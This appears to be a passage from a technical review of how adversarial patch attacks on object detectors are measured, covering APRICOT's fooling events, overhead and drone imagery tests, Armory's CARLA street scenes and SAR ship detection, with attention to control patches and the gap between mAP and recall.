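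This is far below the clean score of 49.0% for a Faster R-CNN on COCO in *Segment and Complete*, but the patches may not be the cause. The two scores come from different photographs and different versions of the detector, and the detector might score just as low on these scenes with no patch in them. Braunegg and colleagues suggest adding COCO's own photographs when an experiment needs images without patches. Those can show whether a defence raises false alarms on ordinary images, but they can't serve as a baseline for the patch photographs because they show different scenes.

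### Fooling events

Instead of a drop in mAP, Braunegg and colleagues report how often a patch causes a "fooling event". This is a detection that meets three conditions:

- its IoU with the labelled patch is at least 0.10
- its confidence is above 0.30
- its box is no more than twice as large as the patch's labelled box

In a targeted fooling event, the box must also have the class that the patch was designed to produce. The rate is the share of labelled patches with at least one event, so ten boxes on one patch count once.

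The IoU threshold was set low because detectors sometimes draw many small boxes inside a patch. The confidence threshold was the standard one for the detectors' software. Fooling events and other detections had similar confidences, so raising the confidence threshold enough to remove the false boxes would also have removed many real objects.

The table shows each detector's results on the patches made to attack it. For the digital test, Braunegg and colleagues pasted each patch into 15 random COCO images.

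| Detector | Any class, digital | Any class, printed | Intended class, digital | Intended class, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 89% | 43% | 50% | 17% |
| SSD | 70% | 20% | 23% | 6% |
| RetinaNet | 78% | 29% | 39% | 3% |

The printed patches did much worse, but they were also much smaller in the image. The digital patches filled between 5% and 25% of the image, compared with about 2% for most printed ones. Among patches that filled less than 10%, Faster R-CNN reported the intended class on 7% of the digital patches and 15% of the printed ones. The overall fall from 50% to 17% is therefore a poor measure of how much printing and photographing weakened the patches. Size doesn't explain every difference, because among the same small patches, the detector reported some class on 80% of the digital ones and 41% of the printed ones.

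Size mattered within the photographs too. Each cell below gives the rate for any class, followed by the rate for the intended class.

| Detector | Patch under 10% of image | 10% to 20% | Over 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 41% / 15% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| SSD | 14% / 1% | 63% / 41% | 100% / 67% |
| RetinaNet | 27% / 1% | 51% / 38% | 100% / 0% |

The rates for larger patches come from very few photographs. Faster R-CNN's overall rates of 43% and 17% are so close to its rates for small patches that only about 6 to 12 of its 344 photographs can have shown a patch filling at least 10% of the image. The 100% rates are therefore weak evidence of what a large printed patch would do in a new place.

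### What a blank card might do

A detector may draw a box on any colourful card in a park, whether or not anyone optimised the pattern. Without control patches, the photographs cannot show how often this happens, but some results suggest it matters.

RetinaNet drew a box of some class on 29% of the patches made against it, 34% of those made against Faster R-CNN and 30% of those made against SSD. Optimising a patch against RetinaNet therefore gave no visible advantage by this measure, although the three groups of patches appeared in different scenes. Faster R-CNN drew a box on 43% of the patches made against it, but also on 39% and 33% of the patches in the other two groups.

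The false classes also varied with the shape of the card. In the photographs, detectors often labelled round patches as kites, umbrellas, frisbees or doughnuts, and square ones as televisions, handbags or books. A plain disc might have produced some of the same boxes.

Faster R-CNN drew a box on 78% of the patches photographed at a severe angle, compared with 42% of those photographed nearly head-on, but it never reported the intended class for the severely angled ones. *APRICOT* suggests that the patterns may look unnaturally object-like to a detector even when it cannot recognise the intended class. That is possible, but only about 15 photographs were taken at such an angle, and a detector might also mistake a tilted blank card for a kite or a surfboard.

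A box labelled with the intended class is better evidence that the pattern has an effect, because a detector is unlikely to label a blank card a microwave. But the pattern may work only by looking like the object. Some of the "apple" patches contain shapes that look like apples, and a detector may also report an apple in an ordinary picture of one. To test whether the optimised pattern does more than that, a tester would need to compare it with a photograph of an apple, printed at the same size and put in the same place.

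### A correct box around a bench

Suppose someone lays a patch on a bench, and the detector correctly finds the bench. The patch's box is 100 by 100 pixels and lies wholly inside the bench's box, which is 500 by 200. The boxes share 10,000 pixels and together cover 100,000, so their IoU is exactly 0.10. Under the overlap rule alone, the correct "bench" detection counts as a fooling event.

Braunegg and colleagues added the size limit because they foresaw this. The bench's box is ten times as large as the patch's, so they would discard it. But later papers have restated their rule without the limit. *DisPatch* (2025), which tests a defence on the 873 test photographs, counts an attack as successful if a box "wrongly predicted" by the detector has a confidence over 0.3 and an IoU of 0.1 with the patch. The word "wrongly" would exclude the bench if someone checked each box against the real objects,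 but the stated rule doesn't specify how to do this.

*Segment and Complete* also leaves out the size limit, though it requires the intended class. Its defence lowered the targeted success rate on the 138 development photographs from 7.97% to 2.17%, or from 11 photographs to 3. With counts this small, one or two correct detections of real objects would matter. A defence that masks the patch perfectly may leave the box around a real object in place, and the tester would then record a failure of the defence.

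No simple rule avoids every mistake. The table shows four possible boxes for a 100-by-100 patch meant to look like a suitcase. The first two are correct detections of real objects behind the patch, and the last two are false detections on the patch. Each column after the first two starts from an IoU of at least 0.10 and adds at most one condition.

| Detector's box | IoU with patch | Overlap rule alone | With size limit | With IoU of at least 0.50 | With intended class |
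|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real bench, 500 × 200 | 0.10 | Counts | Discarded | Discarded | Discarded |
| Real suitcase, 120 × 150 | 0.56 | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| False "kite" inside patch, 60 × 60 | 0.36 | Counts | Counts | Discarded | Discarded |
| False "suitcase" around patch, 110 × 200 | 0.45 | Counts | Discarded | Discarded | Counts |

Raising the IoU threshold removes the bench from the count but also removes both false boxes. In practice this may have little effect on the results, since Braunegg and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.50 lowered the rates only slightly. Most small false boxes appeared alongside a larger one that still counted.

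Counting only boxes labelled with the intended class has a greater effect. In the photographs of patches made against Faster R-CNN, it lowers that detector's rate from 43% to 17%. The requirement is reasonable if the attacker needs the detector to report a suitcase, but not if any phantom object would be enough. It also fails when the patch is near a real object of the class it imitates, as in the second row.

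A more direct solution is to use the labels for ordinary objects. A tester can first match the detector's boxes to these objects and then count only the unmatched boxes on the patch. This gives the right answer in all four rows if the labels are complete. But if the detector draws a box around the bench and gives it the wrong class, the box would still be unmatched, and the tester could attribute it to the patch even if the detector would have made the same mistake without the patch.

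A blank patch in the same place would help with that case. If the detector also calls the bench a couch when the patch is blank, the adversarial pattern did not cause the error. But the tester needs to compare the boxes themselves, because noting only whether each photograph has an event can miss real changes. Suppose the overlap rule counts the correct bench box as an event with the blank patch. If the adversarial patch then removes that box and adds a false "kite", both photographs have an event and the difference is zero.

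Taking the same photograph twice in a public place is difficult. Dynamic APRICOT, a later dataset described by Armory, removes the need to do so. It has over 1,000 photographs of 15 scenes with green screens where the patches would go. Software can insert any pattern into the green area and adjust it to the scene's lighting, so a grey patch and an adversarial patch can have exactly the same position. Armory gives the rates at which two attacks produced the intended class, 99% and 56%, but no rate for a grey patch. The patches are also rendered, so the comparison leaves out printing errors.

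### Whether to discard or count these boxes

*Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* discards the boxes drawn on the patch, which Braunegg and colleagues count. Discarding them is right for a study of whether a patch makes the detector miss objects elsewhere in the image, no matter how harmful the false boxes are.

Saha and colleagues also argue more broadly that adding false positives is not an effective attack in real applications, because a self-driving car may do more harm by failing to detect pedestrians than by detecting many who are not there. Braunegg and colleagues, however, regard phantom objects as a threat in themselves, because they could lead a system to take "pointless or dangerous actions".

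Suppose a tester has 100 photographs of a road, each with one pedestrian and a patch on a nearby wall. Compared with a blank patch, the adversarial patch causes the detector to miss the pedestrian in 5 photographs and to report a pedestrian on the patch, where there is none, in 40. The 5% rate is relevant to estimating how often a car using the detector might hit a person, and boxes on the patch should not affect it. Those boxes should be counted when estimating how often the car might brake for nothing, because they are the false detections that make up the 40% rate.

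Saha and colleagues may well be right that one missed pedestrian is worse than one phantom, which is a reason to give phantoms less weight but still count them. If a phantom is a tenth as harmful as a miss, the 40 phantoms in this example do almost as much harm as the 5 misses.

The fooling rate counts only the boxes drawn on the patch. On the 873 test photographs, one Faster R-CNN drew 4,428 boxes with a confidence above 0.3, and 273 of them were fooling events. The rate ignores the other 4,155, so it would not change even if a patch had hidden half the people in the scene.

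The same gap can make a defence look better than it is, because a detector that never draws a box has a fooling rate of zero. Armory tested heavy image compression as a defence and scored the patches as if they were real objects of the intended class, so a lower score is better for the defender. Compression lowered that score from 5.70% to 4.59%, but it also lowered the mAP for ordinary objects from 8.76% to 7.83%, so some of the apparent protection may come from the detector performing worse overall.

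*Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) reports separate results for each type of attack in a physical test in a mock-up of an unstaffed shop. Average success rates on a snack detector were 69.1% for patches meant to hide a product, 24.0% for those meant to create a false one, and 10.1% for those meant to change a product's class. In a real shop, hiding a product could let a customer leave without paying for it, and creating a false one could add a charge for something nobody took. Many patches that failed to change a product's class still made the detector less likely to find the product, an effect that a shop would overlook if it counted only wrong classes.

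## Patches in overhead images and the gap between precision and recall

If a patch both hides real objects and attracts false boxes, comparing mean average precision (mAP) with mean average recall (mAR) can help show which effect lowered the score. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues reported both measures in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022). They first pasted patches digitally into aerial and satellite images, with a random patch as the control, and then filmed printed patches in the California desert.

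### Three datasets and two sizes of patch

The researchers took Faster R-CNN models trained on COCO and tuned each one on a different set of overhead images:

- xView, satellite images with 60 classes, including trucks, buildings and storage tanks
- COWC (Cars Overhead With Context), images taken from aircraft, with four classes of vehicle
- OATML, drone images of a Humvee in the desert, with "Humvee" as the only class

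For each model, they optimised one patch of 160 by 160 pixels and one of 320 by 320, using Lee and Kolter's method, which maximises the detector's error. The control for each was a patch of the same size with random pixel values. They scored the results by COCO's rules, allowing up to 100 boxes per image. Each cell below gives mAP followed by mAR.

| Patch | xView | COWC | OATML |
|---|---|---|---|
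| None | 0.05 / 0.12 | 0.45 / 0.62 | 0.71 / 0.77 |
| Small, random | 0.04 / 0.11 | 0.40 / 0.56 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| Small, trained | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.19 / 0.49 | 0.14 / 0.74 |
| Large, random | 0.03 / 0.07 | 0.27 / 0.38 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| Large, trained | 0.02 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.02 / 0.73 |

The xView scores are too low to support firm conclusions. The clean mAP is 0.05, compared with about 0.22 for the baseline model that the xView competition organisers released. The large random patch seems to cause two thirds of the drop, but because the scores have only two decimal places, the true share could be anywhere from a third to all. A fourth model, which the researchers did not tune, had an mAP of 0.00 on COWC with nothing added, so no patch could lower its score.

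### How much of the drop a random patch explains

On COWC, the large trained patch lowered mAP from 0.45 to 0.00, and the random patch of the same size lowered it to 0.27. The random patch therefore accounts for this share of the drop:

(0.45 − 0.27) ÷ (0.45 − 0.00) = 40%

For the small patch, the share is (0.45 − 0.40) ÷ (0.45 − 0.19), or about 19%. Allowing for rounding, it lies between 15% and 23%. A stronger trained pattern could not have reduced the 40%, because mAP was already zero.

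The area the random patches cover may explain nearly all of their effect. Hartnett and colleagues cut the xView images into squares of 512 by 512 pixels, of which the small patch covers 10% and the large one 39%. The random patches lowered mAR on COWC by the same proportions, from 0.62 to 0.56 with the small patch and to 0.38 with the large one. If the COWC images were also 512 pixels square (the paper gives this size only for xView), the detector lost about as many vehicles as one would expect the patch to cover. The noise pattern itself would then have had little effect on detection outside the patch.

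The OATML test frames are much larger, at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, so even the large patch covers only 5% of each one. The random patches did not change mAP on these frames.

A random pattern can account for a larger share of the drop in mAP when it lies on each car. Woo and Lee also tuned their detector on COWC, and on ordinary images their random roof pattern caused 72% of the drop that the optimised one did. They repeated the test with simulated rain, fog and other weather, which lowered mAP to 34.2% without any pattern. Adding the random pattern lowered it to 16.5%, and adding the optimised one instead lowered it to 7.1%, so the random pattern caused 65% of the drop that the optimised one did.

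A control patch that covers an object may lower the score without hiding anything needed for detection. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) showed this with radar images in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a companion RAND report. They trained a detector to find ten types of military vehicle, then added the simulated reflection of a corner reflector, a small metal object that appears as a bright spot on radar. They did not optimise the spot's shape. Spots at the centre of the vehicles lowered mAP from 57% to 32%, while spots at random positions left it at 57%.

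After the researchers retrained the detector on images with reflectors at the centre of the vehicles, its mAP on such images was 56%. Retraining cannot restore information that a cover hides, so most of the 25-point loss probably came from the unfamiliar look of the spots. The retrained detector may have used the spots to locate vehicles, but they could not have indicated which of the ten types each vehicle was. Retraining the COWC detector on images with random patches could similarly separate the effect of covering from that of unfamiliarity.

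### High recall and almost no precision

On OATML, the large trained patch lowered mAP from 0.71 to 0.02 but mAR only from 0.77 to 0.73, so the detector still drew a box around nearly as many vehicles as before.

If a few more misses had been the only change, mAP would have fallen roughly in proportion to recall, to about 0.67. The remaining explanation for the rest of the drop is false boxes, many of which must have ranked above the true ones, as in the ten-car example. Badly placed boxes cannot explain it, because they would have lowered mAR too, which also averages over strict IoU thresholds. OATML has only one class, so every false box is ranked in the same list as the boxes on real vehicles.

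Dividing mAP by mAR gives a rough measure of the problem. The precision-recall curve stops at the highest recall the detector reaches, so dividing the area under it by that recall gives the average precision over the part of the curve that exists. (With several classes, as in COWC, this is only approximate.)

| Patch | mAP ÷ mAR, COWC | mAP ÷ mAR, OATML |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Small, random | 0.71 | 0.93 |
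| Small, trained | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Large, random | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Large, trained | Too little recall to calculate | 0.03 |

The random patches hardly changed the ratio on either dataset, so where they lowered mAP, it was by causing misses. The trained patches lowered the ratio sharply. Under the large trained patch on OATML, the unrounded ratio was 0.027, or about one true box in every 37. Allowing for rounding in the mAP, there were roughly 30 to 50 false boxes for each vehicle the detector found.

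On COWC, the small trained patch lowered mAP by more than half compared with the random patch, from 0.40 to 0.19, but lowered mAR only from 0.56 to 0.49. Most of its extra damage therefore came from false boxes. The random patch accounts for 19% of the total drop in mAP but 46% of the total drop in mAR, so mAP would mislead a tester who wanted to know how well the trained pattern hides cars. At the large size, the random patch accounts for about 40% of the drop in either measure.

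The detector's training error is further evidence that the boxes stayed in place. Faster R-CNN's error is the sum of four parts. Two measure errors in whether an object is present and what class it belongs to, and two measure errors in its position. As Hartnett and colleagues optimised the patches, the part for the object's class rose most, while one position part hardly changed and the other fell. The rise in class error does not distinguish false boxes from misses, however, because it can occur both when the detector labels background as a vehicle and when it labels a vehicle as background.

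Zhang and colleagues write in summary that their digital attacks reduced "object-detection rates to nearly zero" for all three models. They define these rates as mAP in an endnote. A reader who skipped the note would probably conclude that the detectors no longer found the vehicles, but the OATML model's recall fell by only 4 points.

### Recall with up to 100 boxes

The mAR score counts up to 100 boxes per image, so a correct box can count even after its confidence has fallen sharply. The mAR of 0.73 therefore does not show that an operator would still have seen the vehicles. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.detection.faster_rcnn* sets a default confidence cut-off of only 0.05 and keeps at most 100 boxes per image. Hartnett and colleagues used PyTorch but do not report their settings.

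Suppose the detector gives a vehicle a confidence of 0.95 without a patch. In one case, the patch causes 36 false boxes at 0.99 and leaves the vehicle at 0.95. In another, it causes 36 false boxes at 0.50 and lowers the vehicle to 0.06. If every image gives the same result, the two cases have identical mAP and mAR. But an operator who uses a confidence threshold of 0.5 sees the vehicle among many false alarms in the first case and only the false alarms in the second.

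Hartnett and colleagues' example pictures give some evidence of this kind of suppression. The detector drew many false boxes on OATML images, and in some of these images it also failed to report the Humvee. But Hartnett and colleagues attribute these pictures to the model tuned on xView, so they may not show the model that had an mAR of 0.73.

The limit of 100 boxes can also make mAR too low. If a patch produces 100 false boxes with higher confidence than the true ones, the program discards the true boxes and counts the objects as misses. This could explain some of the drop in mAR on COWC, from 0.38 with the large random patch to 0.01 with the trained one. Scoring the same images again with a higher limit would show how much of the drop comes from discarded true boxes.

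COCO's rules also include lower limits on the number of detections per image, and a table in *Comparative analysis of deep learning image detection algorithms* lists average recall at limits of 1, 10 and 100. If each OATML image contains one Humvee, recall with a single box would show how often the Humvee's box ranked above every false box on the patch. If recall were much higher with 100 boxes, that would confirm that false boxes were outranking true ones, though it would not show whether the true boxes had lost confidence.

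Some newer work on overhead images measures confidence directly. *ARMOR* (2026), which tests a defence for aerial detectors, reports the average confidence across all labelled objects alongside AP. In the example above, that average would be 0.95 in the first case and 0.06 in the second. Another option is to count misses and false boxes separately at a fixed threshold. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026), a study of radar images, reports that its patch lowered mAP and caused the detector to miss 41.3% of objects and draw 1.02 false boxes per image.

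### A Jeep in the desert

For the physical test, Hartnett and colleagues hired a drone photographer to film a Jeep Wrangler driving around a property in Kern County, California. The drone flew mostly at 400 feet (about 120 metres), and the team recorded 22 video sequences, with and without patches. The main patches were 4 feet (1.2 metres) square. The team attached some patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route.

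They found no frame in which a patch worked as intended. In the frames they show with a patch on the Jeep's roof, the detector drew no false boxes on the patch and still detected the Jeep, but labeled it a haul truck, a truck or, in one close view, a building.

Attaching a patch to the Jeep made it easy to test many backgrounds, but the researchers acknowledge that this would be a poor way to hide a vehicle. The detector draws false boxes on this kind of patch, so even if the patch suppressed the Jeep's own box, several others would appear in the same place and an operator would still have something to investigate. The test would also have been hard to score, because a box drawn on the patch might overlap the Jeep enough to count as a correct detection. Placing the patch on the ground beside the road avoids both problems.

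Zhang and colleagues describe what appears to be the same filming and report a small effect at lower altitude. At about 100 feet, two of the models detected the unpatched Jeep as one object and the patched Jeep as two. The effect disappeared above roughly that height. The patches were not designed to split the Jeep's box, so this does not necessarily contradict the paper. The split resembles the fragmented boxes that Cao and colleagues do not consider a real failure. The report shows individual frames with and without patches but gives no counts, so some of the splitting could be ordinary flicker.

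### Checks on the failed attack

An attack can fail because of a simple mistake, such as a faulty patch file or a bad print. To check for this, Hartnett and colleagues photographed the printed patches at close range with mobile phones and ran the xView model on the pictures. The model drew many false boxes on the patches, which was one of the two intended effects, so printing probably had not destroyed the patterns. The researchers could not tell whether the patches also had the other intended effect, suppressing detections of objects around them.

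They also photographed a white wall, and the model drew no boxes on it, so it does not draw boxes on everything photographed at close range. This does not show that the optimised patterns caused the false boxes on the patches, because a white wall has no edges, colours or texture that the model could mistake for an object. The model was trained on satellite images full of small, cluttered shapes, and might have drawn boxes on any busy poster.

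The random patches from the digital test, printed on the same paper and photographed from the same distance, would have been a better control. The researchers note that a worthwhile attack should do better than printouts of ordinary textures, but they considered this comparison unimportant because the physical patches performed so poorly. That is reasonable for the drone footage, where the patches had no effect. But the close-up photographs did show an effect and had no comparable control.

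The team also digitally pasted an adversarial patch into a desert image, and the attack worked, so the desert scenery and the model's unfamiliarity with it were not enough to prevent it. Together with the close-up photographs, this suggests that the patches failed because of how they appeared to the drone's camera, for example their size in the image or the light on them. The model also drew no false boxes on the patches in a phone photograph of the Jeep with several attached, so the failure was not limited to the drone.

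They suspect that size was the main cause. Each pixel in the xView images represents 30 centimetres of ground, so a patch 160 pixels wide covers a square 48 metres on each side. The printed patch was about 40 times smaller in each direction. In a digital example, shrinking either the patch or the image to 89.5% of its size completely removed the patch's effect.

That example does not isolate the effect of size, because resizing an image also blends neighbouring pixels and can destroy fine detail in the pattern. Hartnett and colleagues tried several resizing methods and used the one that weakened the patch least. They also optimised one patch to work at anywhere from half to twice its original size, but saw no noticeable improvement. Blurring the patch slightly without changing its size would be a further control.

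### Limits of the desert result

The desert evaluation was partly qualitative. Zhang and colleagues inspected frames but did not report a detection rate, mAP or mAR for the footage with or without patches. They write only that the models located the unpatched Jeep in most frames. Inspection can show that a patch didn't hide the Jeep consistently, but a fall in the detection rate from 80% to 70% could easily go unnoticed. Labelling the Jeep in a sample of frames from each recording would have made such a difference measurable.

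Zhang and colleagues also argue that a patch that worked in 99% of frames would not hide a moving vehicle for long. At 30 frames per second, the detector would find the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average. They state in a note that this calculation assumes errors in different frames are unrelated. The vase test showed how wrong that assumption can be, since YOLOv2 missed the vase in all 500 frames of one condition. If the 1% of frames in which the patch fails all come from one stretch of road, the vehicle could go undetected for several minutes elsewhere.

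Hartnett and colleagues tested only one attack method. Lee and Kolter had included random changes of size, angle and brightness to make patches work in the physical world, but Hartnett and colleagues left these out for every patch except the one they optimised for different sizes. They trained each model for only one to eight hours on a single graphics processor. They do not claim that every physical attack on an overhead detector would fail. Du and colleagues had already measured lower objectness scores from 40 and 60 metres with printed roof patches of similar size, though they used another detector and different cameras.

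## Simulated streets in Armory: counting each kind of error separately

Comparing mAP with mAR showed only indirectly that the overhead patches had added false boxes. Testers can also fix a confidence threshold and count misses and false boxes directly. Armory, the software used to produce some of the figures for the *APRICOT* photographs, does this for simulated street scenes.

Armory is an open-source platform for testing attacks and defences. Two Six Labs built it with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency, for the Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme. A tester lists a model, a dataset, an attack and, optionally, a defence in a configuration file, and the software scores the model with and without the attack. All of Armory's attacks and defences follow the format of an IBM toolbox, so testers can swap one for another.

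### The street scenes

One of Armory's scenarios uses images from CARLA, the simulator that *PADetBench* also uses. The detectors are versions of Faster R-CNN trained to find common objects in a city. One takes only a colour image, and another also takes a depth image, which records how far each point is from the camera. The attacker wants to degrade detection in any way. Against the detector that uses depth, the attacker can alter the patch's apparent depth as well as its colours.

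Armory's *Adversarial Datasets* describes a street-level test set in which a green panel fills at most 1% of the image, equivalent to a square about 69 pixels wide in an 800 by 600 pixel image. As in Dynamic APRICOT, the software inserts the pattern into the panel and adjusts it to the scene's lighting.

### Five measures

The scenario's five measures are mAP and four counts of what happened to objects and boxes. The documentation for a successor library, Armory's *metrics package*, defines the four counts:

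- True positive rate: the share of labelled objects for which the detector returns a box with the correct class, an IoU above the IoU threshold and a confidence above the confidence threshold.
- Misclassification rate: the share of labelled objects for which it returns such a box with the wrong class.
- Disappearance rate: 1 − true positive rate − misclassification rate.
- Hallucinations per image: the number of boxes with a confidence above the threshold whose IoU with every labelled object is below the IoU threshold.

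Both thresholds are 0.5 by default, and the published results probably used that value. This is not certain, because Armory's *Measurement Overview* describes the CARLA versions of these measures as using parameters adapted to the scenario but does not list them.

The table applies these definitions to a single labelled person. A "good" box here has an IoU above 0.5.

| What the detector returns | Armory's count | Effect on AP |
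|---|---|---|
| One good "person" box, confidence 0.9 | True positive | Correct box |
| Two good "person" boxes, both at 0.9 | True positive | Correct box and false positive |
| One good "person" box, confidence 0.4 | Disappearance | Correct box, ranked lower |
| One good "car" box, confidence 0.9 | Misclassification | Miss for people, false positive for cars |
| "Person" box with an IoU of 0.45, confidence 0.9 | Disappearance and hallucination | Miss and false positive |
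| No box | Disappearance | Miss |

A "disappeared" person may therefore still have a low-confidence or slightly misplaced box. A "hallucination" may be a badly placed box on a real person. The definitions also do not specify the result when an object has two good boxes, one with the right class and one with the wrong class.

The software computes mAP from the whole dataset, but computes the other measures for each image and then averages them. Suppose the detector misses both cars in one image and finds all eight in another. The average true positive rate is 50%, although the detector found 80% of the cars.

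### One row of the results

Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* gives results for several attacks. The row below is for the Adversarial Patch attack on the detector that uses colour and depth, tested on 20 street-level images. The attack optimised the pattern for up to 1,000 steps. The results come from Armory version 0.15.4, which dates from January 2023 or earlier.

| Measure | Benign, no defence | Attacked, no defence | Benign, defended | Attacked, defended |
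|---|---|---|---|---|
| mAP | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| True positive rate | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Misclassification rate | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Disappearance rate | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Hallucinations per image | 1.0 | 22.55 | 1.45 | 13.70 |

Without a defence, the attack reduced mAP by 44%, but the true positive rate fell by only 19 percentage points. Those losses alone would have lowered mAP roughly in proportion, to about 0.72. False boxes probably explain most of the remaining drop, since the detector drew 451 of them across the 20 images under attack, compared with 20 before. The misclassification rate hardly changed, so the attack did not work mainly by changing the classes of real objects.

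The average of 22.55 could still come mostly from a few images. Armory can save the count for each image, and publishing those counts would show how evenly the false boxes were spread across images.

Other rows show that mAP can also hide the opposite problem. Robust DPatch, the second attack in the table below, is based on Lee and Kolter's method. Each cell gives the benign value followed by the value under attack, both without a defence.

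| Detector and attack | mAP | True positive rate | Hallucinations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and depth, Adversarial Patch | 0.90 → 0.50 | 0.94 → 0.75 | 1.0 → 22.55 |
| Colour only, Robust DPatch | 0.79 → 0.72 | 0.82 → 0.65 | 4.10 → 4.80 |

The two attacks reduced the true positive rate by similar amounts, 19 and 17 points, but one lowered mAP by 0.40 and the other by only 0.07. For an operator concerned with how many objects the detector stops reporting, the attacks are about equally harmful.

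mAP fell by only 0.07, from 0.79. If it had fallen in proportion to the number of lost objects, it would have dropped to about 0.63. Many of the lost objects probably still had correct boxes with confidences below the threshold, and those boxes still count towards mAP. The difference between pooling all predictions and averaging by image may also have contributed.

The true positive, misclassification and disappearance rates should add up to 1 by definition, and in the published results they do, apart from rounding, in every row but one. In the test of the colour-and-depth detector on overhead images, the rates under attack are 0.23, 0.01 and 0.72, which add up to 0.96, so at least one of them must be wrong.

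### What the defence recovered

In the colour-and-depth row, the defence recovered 8 of the 19 percentage points lost from the true positive rate (42%) and removed 41% of the extra hallucinations. But it recovered only 0.07 of the 0.40 lost from mAP (about 18%).

A defence can remove many errors before mAP improves much. For example, if 30 false "car" boxes rank above ten correct ones, AP is 10/40, or 0.25. Removing 12 of the 30 false boxes (40%) raises AP to 10/28, or 0.36, which recovers only 14% of the lost AP.

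The pattern was different on a separate development set of 31 images. The same attack lowered mAP from 0.87 to 0.66, and the defence raised it to 0.76, recovering almost half of the loss. But the disappearance rate barely improved, from 0.11 to 0.10. With so few images, one or two unusual scenes can change these comparisons. In the 20-image test, a single image can shift an average rate by up to 0.05.

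It is also unclear which defence these figures are for. Armory lists JPEG compression as the scenario's baseline defence. However, it gives no defended results for Adversarial Patch on the colour-only detector, because the compression code was not fully differentiable and so the attack could not be optimised through it. The colour-and-depth detector has defended results for this attack, so its defence was probably something else. It may have been the "robust fusion" version of that detector, which the software includes.

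For Robust DPatch on the colour-only detector, compression reduced hallucinations under attack from 4.80 to 4.0 per image, but also lowered the true positive rate under attack from 0.65 to 0.60. A tester who compared only the drops from each benign score would miss this lower rate, because the true positive rate fell by 17 points without compression and 15 points with it. The drop was smaller with compression only because compression had already lowered the benign rate from 0.82 to 0.75.

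### A green panel in every image

According to Armory, every CARLA image contains a green panel, even the benign ones, and the dataset has no version without it. The benign scores therefore already reflect any objects the panel hides and any false boxes the detector draws on it. This makes the panel a control patch, so the drop in mAP from 0.90 to 0.50 excludes occlusion.

How much the panel itself reduces detection is unknown. The reduction is probably small, because the panel is small and the benign true positive rate is 0.94, but confirming this would take images without the panel, which a simulator can supply. *Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that recreates a CARLA scene from a configuration file and a random seed, the number that fixes the simulator's random choices. A tester could use it to render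 the same street with and without the panel. The paper's own example also begins with a green patch, but CARLA then renders the adversarial texture as part of the scene, so the texture receives the same shadows and reflections as everything else. Software that inserts a pattern afterwards has to estimate these effects.

Flat green, like flat grey, does not control for the effect of a busy texture, and that effect might explain some of the extra hallucinations. The attack on the second detector also changes the depth image, where an impossible surface might disturb detection even if it were not optimised. A random pattern with random depth changes of the same strength would test both explanations.

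Separate counts cannot replace that control, because the published counts would be the same however much of the effect came from the optimisation. If the random pattern raised the disappearance rate from 0.03 to 0.15, the optimised pattern would have added only 6 of the observed 18 points. If the random pattern left the rate at 0.03, all 18 would be due to the optimisation.

The counts also do not show where the false boxes were. The dataset includes the panel's position, so a tester could count the boxes on the patch separately from those elsewhere. Armory's code includes a script whose name suggests it plots mAP against objects' overlap with the patch, but the baseline results do not include this breakdown.

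### Missed ships in radar images

Direct counts are also useful outside simulated streets. The *Evaluation Metrics* guide for HEART, another testing library, recommends measuring hallucination, disappearance and misclassification separately, alongside mAP. The April 2026 study *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* uses two such counts for ships in synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images, which a moving radar builds from reflected signals. Its patch dims the ships instead of covering them, and the researchers suggest that a jamming signal could produce the same effect. They tested the patch only digitally.

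They compared this patch with three earlier attacks on a mid-sized YOLOv5 detector:

| Patch | mAP at IoU 0.5 | Missed ships | False boxes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9% | 4.0% | 0.043 |
| DPatch | 90.4% | 6.5% | 0.052 |
| Robust DPatch | 92.2% | 8.7% | 0.143 |
| AdvPatch | 64.0% | 30.4% | 0.668 |
| New dimming patch | 37.2% | 41.3% | 1.021 |

Robust DPatch caused more misses than DPatch and nearly three times as many false boxes, even though DPatch lowered mAP more. As in the ten-car example, false boxes that ranked below the correct ones would have barely lowered mAP. The counts of misses and false boxes presumably depend on a fixed confidence threshold, but the paper does not state one.

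The figures also have small inconsistencies. The text gives the clean mAP as 96.7% instead of 97.9%. The researchers selected 100 test images, but an average over 100 images cannot be 0.043 or 1.021, so these values must come from a different number of images or from several runs.

The study has no control patch, and the attacks differ in size and position. DPatch and Robust DPatch were 120 pixels wide in images 256 pixels wide, so each filled 22% of the image, while AdvPatch filled 15%. The researchers placed these three at random but used the ships' labels to position and size the new patch, so some of its advantage may come from better placement. It is also puzzling that misses rose by only 2.5 points with DPatch, since a solid patch of that size should hide roughly a fifth of the ships if they are spread evenly.

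Ships usually look brighter than the surrounding sea in radar images, so a patch that dims them could cause misses whatever its pattern. The method sets the patch's average strength to a chosen fraction of the original brightness in the same area. A uniform patch of that strength would dim each ship by about the same amount without an optimised pattern. If the detector also missed about 41% of the ships under the uniform patch, the misses would not be evidence that the pattern mattered.

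## Scoring only the images that survive a grey patch

A program can paste a grey square into one copy of a photograph and an adversarial patch into the same place in another. A tester then knows which photographs the model fails on with each patch, as well as how often it fails. Liang and colleagues use this pairing in their October 2026 preprint, where they count a failure with the adversarial patch only if the model still detected the person with the grey square. They call the resulting measure the conditional attack success rate (cASR).

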